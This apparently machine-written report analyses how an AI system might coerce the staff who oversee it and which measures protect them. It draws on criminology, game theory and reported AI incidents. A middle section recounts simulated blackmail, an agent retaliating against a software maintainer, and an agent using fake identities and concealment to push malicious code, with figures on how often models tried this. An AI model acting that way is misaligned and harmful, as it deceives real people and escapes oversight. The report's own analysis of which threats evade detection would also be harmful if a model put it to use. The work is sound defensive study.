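# Coercion of the staff who oversee AI systems: how feasible it is and what protects against it

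## Coercion of AI overseers: definitions and the steps a threat must pass through

The people who oversee an advanced AI system can shut it down, withhold it from release, retrain it or restrict what it may do. Coercion of an overseer means threatening one of these people with harm to control whether or how they use these powers. This is an AI safety problem because a system pursuing its own goal could have a reason to avoid shutdown or retraining, and the people who order these steps may be easier to influence than the software that carries them out. The crime is much older than AI, and most of what is known about its chances of success comes from cases involving bank staff, port workers and public officials.

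### Who holds control authority

Control authority is the power to stop, restrict, retrain or approve an AI system, or to change who may do so. Function is a better guide to who holds it than job title. A person has control authority if they can order or carry out a shutdown, approve or refuse a release, or change the system's permissions (the files, networks and accounts it can access). Anyone who holds the credentials (passwords and cryptographic keys) needed to carry out other people's orders also has it, because an administrator with no say in decisions may still be able to undo them.

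Nuclear security offers the closest developed model. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) lists three advantages that insiders have over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. One of these can be enough. For example, a headquarters manager who rarely enters a plant could still issue a counterfeit delivery order. The agency also counts vendors, contractors and regulators' inspectors as potential insiders. By the same reasoning, an outside evaluator whose verdict can delay an AI release should also be protected. Advisers are a borderline case because they cannot stop anything themselves, but someone making threats may still target them.

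### Threats, offers and tricks

Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening harm if they do not, as a robber does with "your money or your life". In *Coercion*, an encyclopedia article on the philosophical debate, Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, which pushes or confines a person's body, from volitional coercion, which arranges a person's options so that complying is the way to avoid harm. Coercing an overseer into a decision is volitional coercion.

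Extortion is coercion that demands money, property or an act, and this report uses it as the general term for the crime. If someone threatens to hurt an engineer's brother unless she restores an AI system's network access, that is extortion. Blackmail is extortion in which the threat is to release information, such as the engineer's medical records. It can be blackmail even if the information is true and releasing it is lawful. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, but tying the report to an unrelated demand makes the proposal wrongful. The same would apply to an AI system that found real evidence of an employee's fraud and threatened to reveal it unless retraining was postponed.

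A bribe is an offer in which the engineer is promised a large sum if she restores access and is no worse off than before if she refuses. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline it is compared with. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines, the normally expected course of events and the morally required one. "Approve the release and the photographs will be deleted" is worded as an offer, but it is a threat when compared with what the engineer is entitled to.

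Persuasion changes an engineer's mind with reasons. For example, the system argues that a shutdown would interrupt a hospital's records service, and she agrees. Deception gives her a false belief, such as that a colleague has already fixed the fault that made her disconnect the system. Impersonation is deception about who is speaking, as when a message in her director's name orders her to reconnect it. Coercion can also involve deception, since a threat may be a bluff. A deceived engineer has nothing to report because she thinks she is doing her job, but a coerced engineer knows that something is wrong and could tell somebody.

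Most theorists, according to Kiener, count a threat as coercion only if the victim gives in, while others think the attempt is enough. It is simplest to call the attempt a threat and keep "coercion" for threats that work. Almost all theorists also assume that the coercer must be a person or group, so a strict reader might conclude that an AI system cannot coerce anyone. This makes little difference to an engineer who receives a threat, because she faces the same choice whether a person or an AI system sent it.

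The law defines these terms differently, and its definitions vary by country. In England and Wales, under section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968*, blackmail is any "unwarranted demand with menaces" made for gain or to cause loss, whether or not a secret is involved. Ireland has a similarly worded offence under the heading *Blackmail, extortion and demanding money with menaces* in the Irish Statute Book. American federal law is much narrower. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that extortion under the Hobbs Act requires obtaining transferable property, so forcing an official to make a recommendation was coercion, not extortion. Crime figures from different countries may therefore cover different offences under the same name.

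### Why a coerced employee counts as an insider

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access does harm, willingly or not. Some organisations have only fairly recently included unwilling harm in their definitions. NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, used to define an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Since May 2023 it has defined an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access or knowledge, and it defines insider risk by the harm that follows from such a person's "action or inaction".

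This view leaves motive out of the definition, but security services still use it to sort cases. In *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2026*, the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) divides insiders into deliberate, influenced and unwitting, and places people whom others have "coerced or incentivised" in the influenced group. The examples it reports seeing in that group involve money or the promise of status, so they are closer to bribery. The IAEA lists coercion among the motives for malicious acts, alongside money, ideology, revenge and ego. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) keeps an older definition of an insider as someone who betrays trust, but grades insiders by external influence, from self-directed to coerced.

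It makes sense to count coerced staff as insider threats, because a threatened administrator's password gives the same access as a corrupt administrator's, and defences against outsiders will stop neither. But *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes intentional insiders as acting for personal benefit or out of a grievance, and unintentional ones as careless or mistaken. A frightened employee who knowingly restores access to protect a relative fits none of these descriptions. A security programme built only on those types would look for resentment and carelessness, and could miss staff who act out of fear.

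Such a person counts as an insider, but coerced people are normally less to blame for what they do, or not to blame at all. Kiener notes that this depends on how serious the threat is compared with the act, so a threat to break someone's windows does not excuse a killing.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI models with authorised access are insiders too. If so, one episode of coercion could involve two insiders, the system and the employee it threatens, and an organisation that monitors only one of them would miss what the other does.

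### The five steps

For a threat against an overseer to change what happens to an AI system, five things must all come about.

1. Leverage: the threatener has something that makes a threat hurt, such as a secret, a known address or a relative within reach. (Leverage that the victim wrongly believes in will also do.)
2. Threat: the threatener makes the threat, and it reaches the person together with a demand.
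3. Compliance: the person does what the threatener demands.
4. Silence: nobody reports the threat in time for others to block or reverse the result.
5. Effect: the coerced act is enough to change what happens to the system.

Write L, T, C, S and E for these events. The chance of success is then

P(success) = P(L) × P(T | L) × P(C | L, T) × P(S | L, T, C) × P(E | L, T, C, S)

where the bar means "given that". This is the ordinary chain rule of probability and involves no assumption about AI or about crime. IAEA's principle of defence in depth, under which an insider would have to get past several layers of measures, rests on a similar thought.

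If each of the five steps had a probability of 0.9, which would be very favourable to the threatener, the product would be about 0.59. Lowering any one of them to 0.05 would reduce the product to about 0.033, or one chance in thirty. These numbers are invented, but the product can never exceed its smallest factor, so a defender who can make one step nearly impossible does not have to block the other four. The arithmetic is the same for any step, so defenders can choose the one that is easiest to weaken or the one they can weaken most reliably.

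Ignoring the word "given" can make the danger look smaller than it is. Suppose half of a workforce has a damaging secret. Under threat, these people comply with probability 0.8 and, having complied, stay silent with probability 0.9. For the other half, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Average compliance is 0.5 and the two silence figures also average 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives a 0.25 chance that someone both complies and stays silent. The true chance is 0.37, because the group more likely to comply is also more likely to stay silent. Among those who comply, 74 percent say nothing. For the same reason, a published reporting rate for all victims cannot simply be used as the fourth term in the formula, since many who report will have refused the demand.

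The formula covers one attempt against one person. A threatener with a 3.3 percent chance of success each time would have about a 49 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts, which matters if an AI system can send messages with almost no effort. But attempts inside one organisation are far from independent, because each additional recipient may report the threat, and a single report can alert all the others.

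The events behind Sekhar show a threat failing partway through these steps. New York State's Comptroller is the sole trustee of a large public pension fund, and the Comptroller's general counsel had advised against an investment. Someone then sent the counsel anonymous e-mails demanding that he recommend it, and threatening otherwise to tell his wife, government officials and the media about an alleged affair. The sender had therefore made a threat and had leverage, or at least a rumour that could serve as leverage. But the threat failed at the third and fourth steps, because the counsel went to the police, who traced some of the e-mails to the home computer of a partner at the investment firm. The fifth step was weak anyway, because the counsel could only recommend, the Comptroller had already decided against the investment, and even the Comptroller's approval would not have bound the fund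 until the parties signed a further agreement.

### Demands to act and demands to refrain

A threatener may demand that an overseer do something, such as grant the system network access, or not do something, such as order a shutdown. The law mostly treats the two alike. The *Theft Act 1968* makes the nature of "the act or omission demanded" immaterial. In Sekhar, the government's lawyers tried to distinguish forcing a recommendation from preventing one, and the U.S. Supreme Court called the distinction nonsensical.

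The distinction is useful for protecting staff because the two demands tend to fail at different steps. Granting access takes a deliberate action under somebody's credentials, which usually leaves a record and which a colleague can notice and reverse. Withholding an order leaves no such trace, and from outside it looks like ordinary judgement or delay. IAEA's examples of insider help include both disabling an alarm and ignoring one, and the second is far harder to prove afterwards. Because an omission is easier to hide, a threatener who demands one is more likely to get past the fourth step.

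The advantage reverses at the fifth step, where forcing someone to grant access becomes more useful to the threatener than forcing someone not to order a shutdown. One act by one person can be enough, because new access may last until somebody finds and removes it. One person's failure to order a shutdown protects the system only while everyone else with the same power also holds back, and the threatener has to keep up the pressure as long as a shutdown remains possible. How much this hinders the threatener depends on how authority is shared.

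Organisations can partly control which kind of demand a threatener must make. If a system runs until somebody stops it, a threatener who wants it kept running only needs staff to do nothing. If its approval lapses unless renewed, the threatener needs somebody to renew it, which is a visible act with a name attached. The drawback is a stream of routine renewals, which people may start to sign without looking.

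### Why the evidence comes from criminology

By early December 2026, there was no confirmed case of an AI system getting what it wanted by threatening an overseer. The closest reports describe blackmail in company stress tests (Mawson, *AI breaks through to the other side*, 2026), malicious files sent to real people (Human Resources Director, *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test*, 2026), and a leak of confidential information (Human Resources Director, *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself*, 2026).

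The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Martin and Mercer warn that because insiders act covertly, organisations mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that there is no threat. Successful coercion would be especially hard to detect if the demand was that the overseer not act, since the victim has a reason to keep quiet and the logs would look normal.

Tests of AI models cannot fill the gap either. Pistillo and colleagues caution that misbehaviour in adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to deployment. Even if it did, a model writing a blackmail message to a fictional manager is evidence only about the second step and perhaps the first. It does not show whether a real manager would give in or tell anyone. Research on criminals who use AI does not yet show this either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, find that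 the use of AI-generated content for blackmail and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited.

Criminologists, by contrast, have studied people under threat directly, and their work bears on compliance and silence, the two steps on which AI research has least to offer. Their findings apply imperfectly to coercion by an AI system. Many extortionists want money, which a victim can often pay without anyone at work noticing, whereas an AI system would need the victim to make a particular decision at work, where other people may be watching. Human extortionists also risk arrest and prison, which would not deter an AI system.

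## What AI systems have done to people who stood in their way

The first evidence that an AI system might threaten the people in charge of it came from simulations. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that models from every developer it tested sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional companies when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or achieve their goals.

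The tests were contrived, as Anthropic largely acknowledges. It deliberately closed off the harmless options, and it notes that models generally preferred ethical routes when they had any. The blackmail rates it measured therefore do not predict how models would behave in real companies, but they do show that the safety training of the time did not rule blackmail out. Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test, which makes it hard to argue that Claude, at least, was only playing along with an obvious fiction.

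Developers have changed their training since then. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the models' own misconduct on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the score, but that improvement did not appear in separate audits. A good result on a well-known blackmail test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, unless we also know how its developer trained it.

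### Pressure on software maintainers

Outside simulations, the clearest cases involve maintainers of open-source software, who decide which proposed changes enter a project. A maintainer has no authority to control an AI system but, like an overseer, can refuse something the system is trying to get.

In February 2026 an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) published an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, who had rejected the agent's code. An attack that follows a refusal is retaliation, and it is extortion only if it comes with a demand. Retaliation can still make later threats more believable, because the next maintainer to reject an agent's code will know that an attack might follow.

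The second case, from July 2026, came to light at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it normally did then. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were involved.

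In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

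The incident was not coercion, however. AISI describes deception and social pressure but mentions no threat to harm the maintainer for refusing. The motive was also different, since AISI believes the agent was trying to complete the exercise, and nothing in its account suggests an attempt to avoid shutdown. The incident adds to the simulations a case in which an AI agent put pressure on a real person, though nobody had told it to deceive or pressure anyone.

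The objection that the conditions were contrived applies here too, but less strongly. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going outside it, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. But AISI had not designed the exercise to provoke this behaviour, and agents did the same in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

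The episode continued after the maintainer refused. The unsanctioned actions ran from 25 to 28 July and stopped only after AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The monitoring was general-purpose and had not been built to watch the agents, so AISI discovered the pressure on the maintainer only because the agent had also produced suspicious traffic.

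### What the replays found

In October, AISI (2026) followed up by examining how much failures of alignment had contributed, meaning failures of a model to act as intended and respect its limits. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full results in the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the most serious run from several points, using a simulator in place of the internet, and varied what the model had been able to learn about the maintainer.

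Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When asked separately, it needed only about four of them to answer more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. An explicit instruction not to attack was much more effective, though the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 replays.

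Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. They found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured carrying on. In 90 percent of its answers, for example, the model cited a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive was to finish the assigned task, but they say this is hard to establish.

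A monitor that reads a model's reasoning to catch threats before they go out may miss one if the reasoning presents the target as fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic reached this conclusion about a separate incident of its own, in which its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5. A model that mistakes a stranger for part of an exercise might do the same with its own supervisor, but this is conjecture, since the replays cover only cybersecurity tasks.

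Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party. They also looked at why models stopped before making an attempt.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
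| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's dispositions might go further. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

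Anthropic's later models clearly did better than Mythos 5, but they were also better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to say whether the models had become better behaved or only more alert to being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

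Models' recognition that they are being tested appears to be shaping their behaviour more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's own figures for the share of audit transcripts in which this appeared to happen: 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for the newer Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how this recognition changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Until somebody measures that, staff who work with the newer models cannot assume that the low rates are accurate.

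### How far evidence about human extorters carries over

An AI system might not try threats first. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to win approval from an AI overseer. Deception raised the approval rate by about 31 percentage points, persuasion by 19 and coercion by only 6. However, a human overseer has far more to lose from a threat than an AI overseer does.

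If an AI system did turn to extortion, its position would differ from a criminal's in several ways. A self-interested extorter has reason to make a threat when

pG > c + qD

where p is the chance that the threat works, G is what the extorter gains if it does, c is the cost of making it, q is the chance of getting caught and D is the loss that follows. Criminologists study people for whom c and D are both considerable. For an AI system, either could be close to zero.

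There is some evidence that threatening people would take an AI system little effort. Within four days in July, agents running Mythos 5 researched maintainers, created several identities and sent messages and files to real people as a sideline to another task. That is one model in one exercise, but there is little reason to think that writing threats would take an agent more effort than writing those messages did. A human extorter who must spend time on each victim will tend to choose people who seem likely to give in, while a system that can write to everyone has no need to choose. One can infer from this that the average recipient of its threats would probably be less likely to comply than the victims in criminological studies.

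More recipients also mean more chances of a report. Suppose that each recipient gives in and keeps quiet with probability s, reports the threat with probability r, and otherwise ignores it. If they decide independently, and a single report is enough to defeat the whole attempt, the chance of success with n recipients is

P(n) = (1 − r)ⁿ − (1 − r − s)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that nobody reports. The second subtracts the chance that nobody reports and nobody gives in. With invented values of s = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the chance of success is 10 percent with one recipient, about 17 percent with four, 8 percent with ten and 1 percent with twenty. If half of the recipients report, adding even a second recipient makes success less likely. Being able to send many messages easily therefore helps the threatener much less than one might expect, provided that reports reach someone who can act on them.

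The July incident partly supports the assumption that one report can be enough, since a single alert led AISI to terminate every run and disable internal access to its most capable models. It also shows how the assumption can fail, because somebody had already challenged the malicious code in public and the agent carried on. A stranger who receives a message from an unfamiliar account may not realise that an AI system sent it, let alone know who operates the system. An overseer who receives a demand about a particular system has a much better idea of whom to tell.

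If an AI system has goals that shutdown or retraining would frustrate, either could take the place of prison as the loss D, though this too is reasoning rather than evidence. But this deterrent is weakest when a threat is most likely, because a system that already faces shutdown has little left to lose by making one, much like a criminal who already expects a life sentence. The inequality also assumes that the extorter weighs consequences, which may not hold. In the replays, Mythos 5 often attacked without considering real-world harm at all, and penalties will not deter a system whose reasoning treats the victim as fictional.

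An AI system's main disadvantage is that it cannot use physical force. In July, the agents acted only through a network connection. A system with that access could publish a secret by itself, but it would need other people to physically hurt anyone, and each person it hired or tricked could refuse, bungle the job or go to the police. This limits what it can carry out more than what it can threaten, since a frightened recipient cannot easily check whether anyone is prepared to act on the threat. Studies of anonymous extortion at a distance will therefore probably apply to AI systems better than studies of gangs whose members live near their victims. No one has yet tested this on people who believed that an AI system was threatening them.

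## How a threatened person weighs compliance, and whether refusing in advance deters threats

Whether an overseer gives in to a threat depends partly on what she expects to lose either way. Suppose for the moment that she thinks only of herself. Let H be the threatened harm, C the cost to her of complying, p the chance that the harm follows if she refuses, and r the chance that it comes anyway after she complies. (In the extorter's inequality above, p meant something else, the chance that the threat works.) Refusing costs her p × H on average. Complying costs her C for certain and a further r × H on average, so she does better by complying only if

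C < (p − r) × H

Suppose H is 100 units of loss, p is 0.3 and r is 0.2. The most she will give up is then 10 units. If she were sure that complying would end the matter, r would be 0 and the limit would rise to 30. If r stayed at 0.2 but her employer halved the harm, for instance by standing by her when a secret came out, the limit would fall from 10 to 5.

Raising r from 0.2 to 0.25 would also lower the limit to 5, and at r = 0.3 she has no reason to give up anything, however severe the harm. A threat influences a self-interested person only to the extent that she believes complying will make her safer. Staff who know that threateners' promises are unreliable are therefore harder to coerce, even if nobody can do anything about the harm itself.

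### The assurance problem

Such promises are worth least in blackmail. A kidnapper loses control of a hostage who is released, but a blackmailer who hands over a photograph can keep a copy, and the victim cannot check. The victim therefore cannot be sure that complying will end the threat, which is known as the assurance problem. The blackmailer can also use the same secret to make another demand. If each demand has a one-half chance of being followed by another of the same size, a victim who meets every demand will meet two on average, so someone willing to give up 30 in all to be rid of the threat should refuse any first demand above 15.

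Kidnappers can also demand more after being paid, for as long as they hold the hostage. In January 1988 the ’Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, kidnapped Cesare Casella in Pavia. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) reports that his family paid one billion lire that August (roughly a million euros today), and that the kidnappers told them to consider it a first instalment. The kidnappers went on to demand more, at one point five billion lire. Casella escaped in January 1990, after 743 days, when he freed himself from the stake his captors had tied him to.

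An overseer has another reason to doubt that complying will end the threats. If an engineer who is being blackmailed over a secret covertly restores a system's network access, she breaks her employer's rules, and the threatener can then threaten to expose that too. H is therefore larger the next time. She can escape by telling someone, but each concession makes that harder.

### Why carrying out a threat may not pay

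It is not obvious why p should be above zero. Once the engineer has refused, publishing her medical records gains the blackmailer nothing, uses up his leverage, and gives the police something to trace. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) distinguishes threats to do what the speaker would want to do anyway, such as fight back if attacked, from threats to do something he would have no incentive to do. The blackmailer's threat is of the second kind, and it works only if the victim believes he would carry it out regardless.

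Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, treats this implausibility as the threatener's main problem. He lists four ways around it: committing irrevocably to the threat, staking something that would be forfeited by not following through, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing (or being) irrational. A threatener can stake a reputation, but Schelling notes that this works only if others can see both the demand and the outcome. The ’Ndrangheta had such an audience in Calabria, whereas an anonymous e-mailer has none and so has less to lose by not carrying out a threat.

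Reinhard Selten's 1976 model of kidnapping shows how much can hang on apparent irrationality. In the version that Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate and extend, the kidnapper demands a sum M, the family offers C, which may be anything from nothing to M, and the kidnapper then releases or kills the hostage. The police catch him with the same probability q in both cases, and he suffers at least as much if they catch him after a killing. Killing therefore always leaves him worse off than release, even if the family offers nothing. A family that was certain of his rationality would pay nothing. Selten accordingly added a chance that the kidnapper kills against his own interest,

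α = a × (1 − C/M)

where a lies between 0 and 1. Full payment reduces this chance to zero, and an offer of nothing leaves it at a. If W is the family's loss when the hostage dies, the kidnapper's best demand is

M = a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q)

With a = 0.3, W = 100 and a negligible chance of capture, the kidnapper should ask for about 23. The compliance formula gives a limit of 30 for the same case (p = 0.3, r = 0). He asks for less because the family would answer a demand for 30 with an offer of 15 and accept the remaining risk. An overseer can seldom make a partial offer, since she can hardly restore half of a system's access, so a threatener could push her closer to the limit.

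To deter someone from carrying out a threat, the expected punishment for carrying it out must be worse than the punishment for only making it. Iqbal and colleagues show that if the police were more likely to catch a kidnapper who released the hostage than one who killed the hostage, killing could become the rational choice. Too small a gap between the penalties for kidnapping and murder can have the same effect. In *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015) studied Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012 and found that deaths became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping closer to the penalty for murder. The trend reversed when Italy later raised the penalty for murder.

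An organisation that would shut down an AI system merely for making a threat faces the same difficulty, because it has no heavier penalty left if the system carries the threat out. Cutting off the system's access at once is better, because it removes the means of carrying out the threat and does not depend on the system's goals. Staff also cannot count on an AI system to drop a threat that has failed. The system may lose almost nothing by publishing a secret, and the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer did so after the refusal, when a human blackmailer would usually have had reason to stop.

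### Does a known policy of refusal deter threats?

A potential victim can also try to influence the threatener's decision before any threat arrives. Schelling thinks the best defence is to do what the threatener wants to prevent before he can make the threat, because nobody can deter a shutdown that has already happened. Failing that, she can make herself visibly unable to comply. Schelling's examples are time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm or locks. The sign matters as much as the lock, because a threatener who does not know that the driver is helpless may commit himself to the threat, and then both lose. Dividing authority among several people, which a later section covers, can likewise make an overseer unable to comply.

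Announcing that one will refuse is a weaker defence, because someone who could comply still might. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that an announcement could still work because a person who has publicly vowed never to give in would lose credibility by doing so, which adds to C. But the threatener can also make a vow, and the essay finds no general answer to who would prevail, even between agents able to read each other's source code. It mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage. By that argument, people would have the advantage over an AI system that could predict them accurately while remaining opaque to them, because it would recognise a genuine resolve to refuse and they could not verify any commitment it made. However, the system would presumably recognise a bluff just as easily.

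Most of the evidence on policies of refusing in advance comes from hostage-taking, and the most favourable result is in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The paper compares three groups of countries: the United States and United Kingdom, which say that they do not pay; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries that reportedly do pay. Its statistical model allows the underlying rate of kidnapping to shift at dates estimated from the data. Terrorists' success in winning concessions encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more between 1978 and 2013.

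The policies differed less in practice than in reputation. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, gives the share of cases in which somebody made a concession:

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
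| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even the ten countries conceded in fewer than a quarter of cases. The early American figure probably includes concessions by other governments, as well as the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran.

Jenkins doubts that refusing concessions deters kidnappers. The United States has had a no-concessions policy since 1973, yet between 1970 and 2016 kidnappers took 356 Americans, more than any other nationality in his comparison. The British, whose government also refuses concessions, came second with 149, followed by the French with 143 and the Germans with 108. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* likewise found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken since 2001, and it attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

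These counts are weak evidence against Brandt and colleagues, however. They are not adjusted for how many Americans or Germans were living or travelling where kidnappers operated, and they cannot show how many more Americans kidnappers would have taken if Washington had paid. Brandt and colleagues try to answer that question, but some of the apparent effect of paying may be due to geography. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda groups took a number of hostages after 2001 in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

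South American governments tried both conceding and refusing at about the same time. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, and in later kidnappings it released 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay refused, and its guerrillas went on kidnapping, often for publicity. Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas there turned to corporations, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins concludes, with some hesitation, that there is better evidence that concessions invite more kidnappings than that refusal prevents them. He thinks catching the kidnappers and breaking up their groups mattered most. In the United States, families routinely paid ransoms, but kidnapping remained uncommon because kidnappers were likely to go to prison.

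Italy tried to prevent ransom payments by freezing the assets of the kidnapped person's family. Magistrates could already order a freeze, and a law of March 1991 made it compulsory. Kidnapping faded away in the 1990s, but most of the decline came earlier. By Barbieri and Mete's count, Italy averaged 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984 and about ten a year from 1985 to 1994. Meanwhile, the drug trade offered better returns, the police had become better at finding kidnappers, and convicted kidnappers lost prison privileges. Officers also shot dead an entire gang at Luino before it could carry out a kidnapping. Barbieri and Mete conclude that the law by itself explains little of the decline. Jenkins similarly finds no discernible decline after Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments.

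Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2019), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, take the opposite view, that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, though it may also lead to more deaths and longer captivity. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) examined 134 Sardinian kidnappings between 1960 and 2010 that the victims survived. It found at first that the 1991 law had no significant effect on how long victims were held. After allowing for a long-term rise in duration, it found that kidnappings under the law were significantly shorter. However, only about 13 percent of the cases came after the law, so this result rests on very few kidnappings.

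The Sardinian data also include only kidnappings that the police knew about. Detotto and colleagues cite a practitioner's account of families who responded to the freeze by not reporting the crime or by raising the ransom through friends. Some of the fall in recorded cases could therefore be due to less reporting. Similarly, an employer that threatened to dismiss anyone who gave in to coercion would raise C, but would also give an employee who had already complied a strong reason not to report it.

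According to Jenkins, a refusal policy may fail to deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, believe it, or care about it. The first problem should matter less with AI systems, since a developer can put its policy in documents that the system reads. Making the policy believable is harder. The US government's policy applied only to the government, so families and companies could still pay, and an employer's policy likewise cannot guarantee that a frightened employee will refuse. A system might also not care about the policy if a few days of confusion among its overseers would serve it as well as their consent.

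Refusal can also lead to harm, and the people who announce the policy are rarely the ones harmed. Jenkins cites a 2015 study by Loertscher and Milton, which found that jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of other Western ones. Hatred of the United States may explain part of the difference. Still, an organisation that tells its staff never to give in is asking them to bear the harm if the threat is real, so it should be ready to protect them.

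### Where the formula fails

The compliance formula applies to a calm person who can estimate four quantities. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the emotional stress of bargaining with a kidnapper, and that stress may determine whether a threatened person complies. Fear can make the harm seem certain. In the first example, this would raise p from 0.3 to 1 and the limit from 10 to 80, even though only the victim's state of mind had changed.

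Shame makes exposure seem worse, which raises H, and it keeps the victim from talking to anyone who could tell her that the threat is probably empty or that complying seldom ends it. Time pressure has a similar effect, because a person with an hour to decide cannot find out whether the threatener has what he claims.

The formula hardly fits threats to children. A parent may refuse to weigh a child's safety against anything, and if H has no limit, the slightest belief that complying would help is enough to make her comply. Better information about r will do little to change her decision unless it convinces her that complying would not help at all. Barbieri and Mete similarly note that the Italian law could not stop relatives from trying everything to save a victim's life.

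A sense of duty makes an overseer less likely to comply, because C then includes the harm that other people may suffer if she does what the threatener wants. Suppose that restoring a system's access would harm her by 5 and others by 200, and that she weighs harm to others at a tenth of harm to herself. C is then 25 rather than 5. With r = 0.2 and a limit of 10, she refuses where a selfish person would comply. With r = 0 and a limit of 30, she complies too, so a sense of duty protects her only if she also doubts the threatener's promise. It protects her less when the demand looks harmless, such as putting off a retraining run by one day. Staff should therefore treat a small request that comes with a threat as seriously as a large one.

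## How often victims of extortion comply

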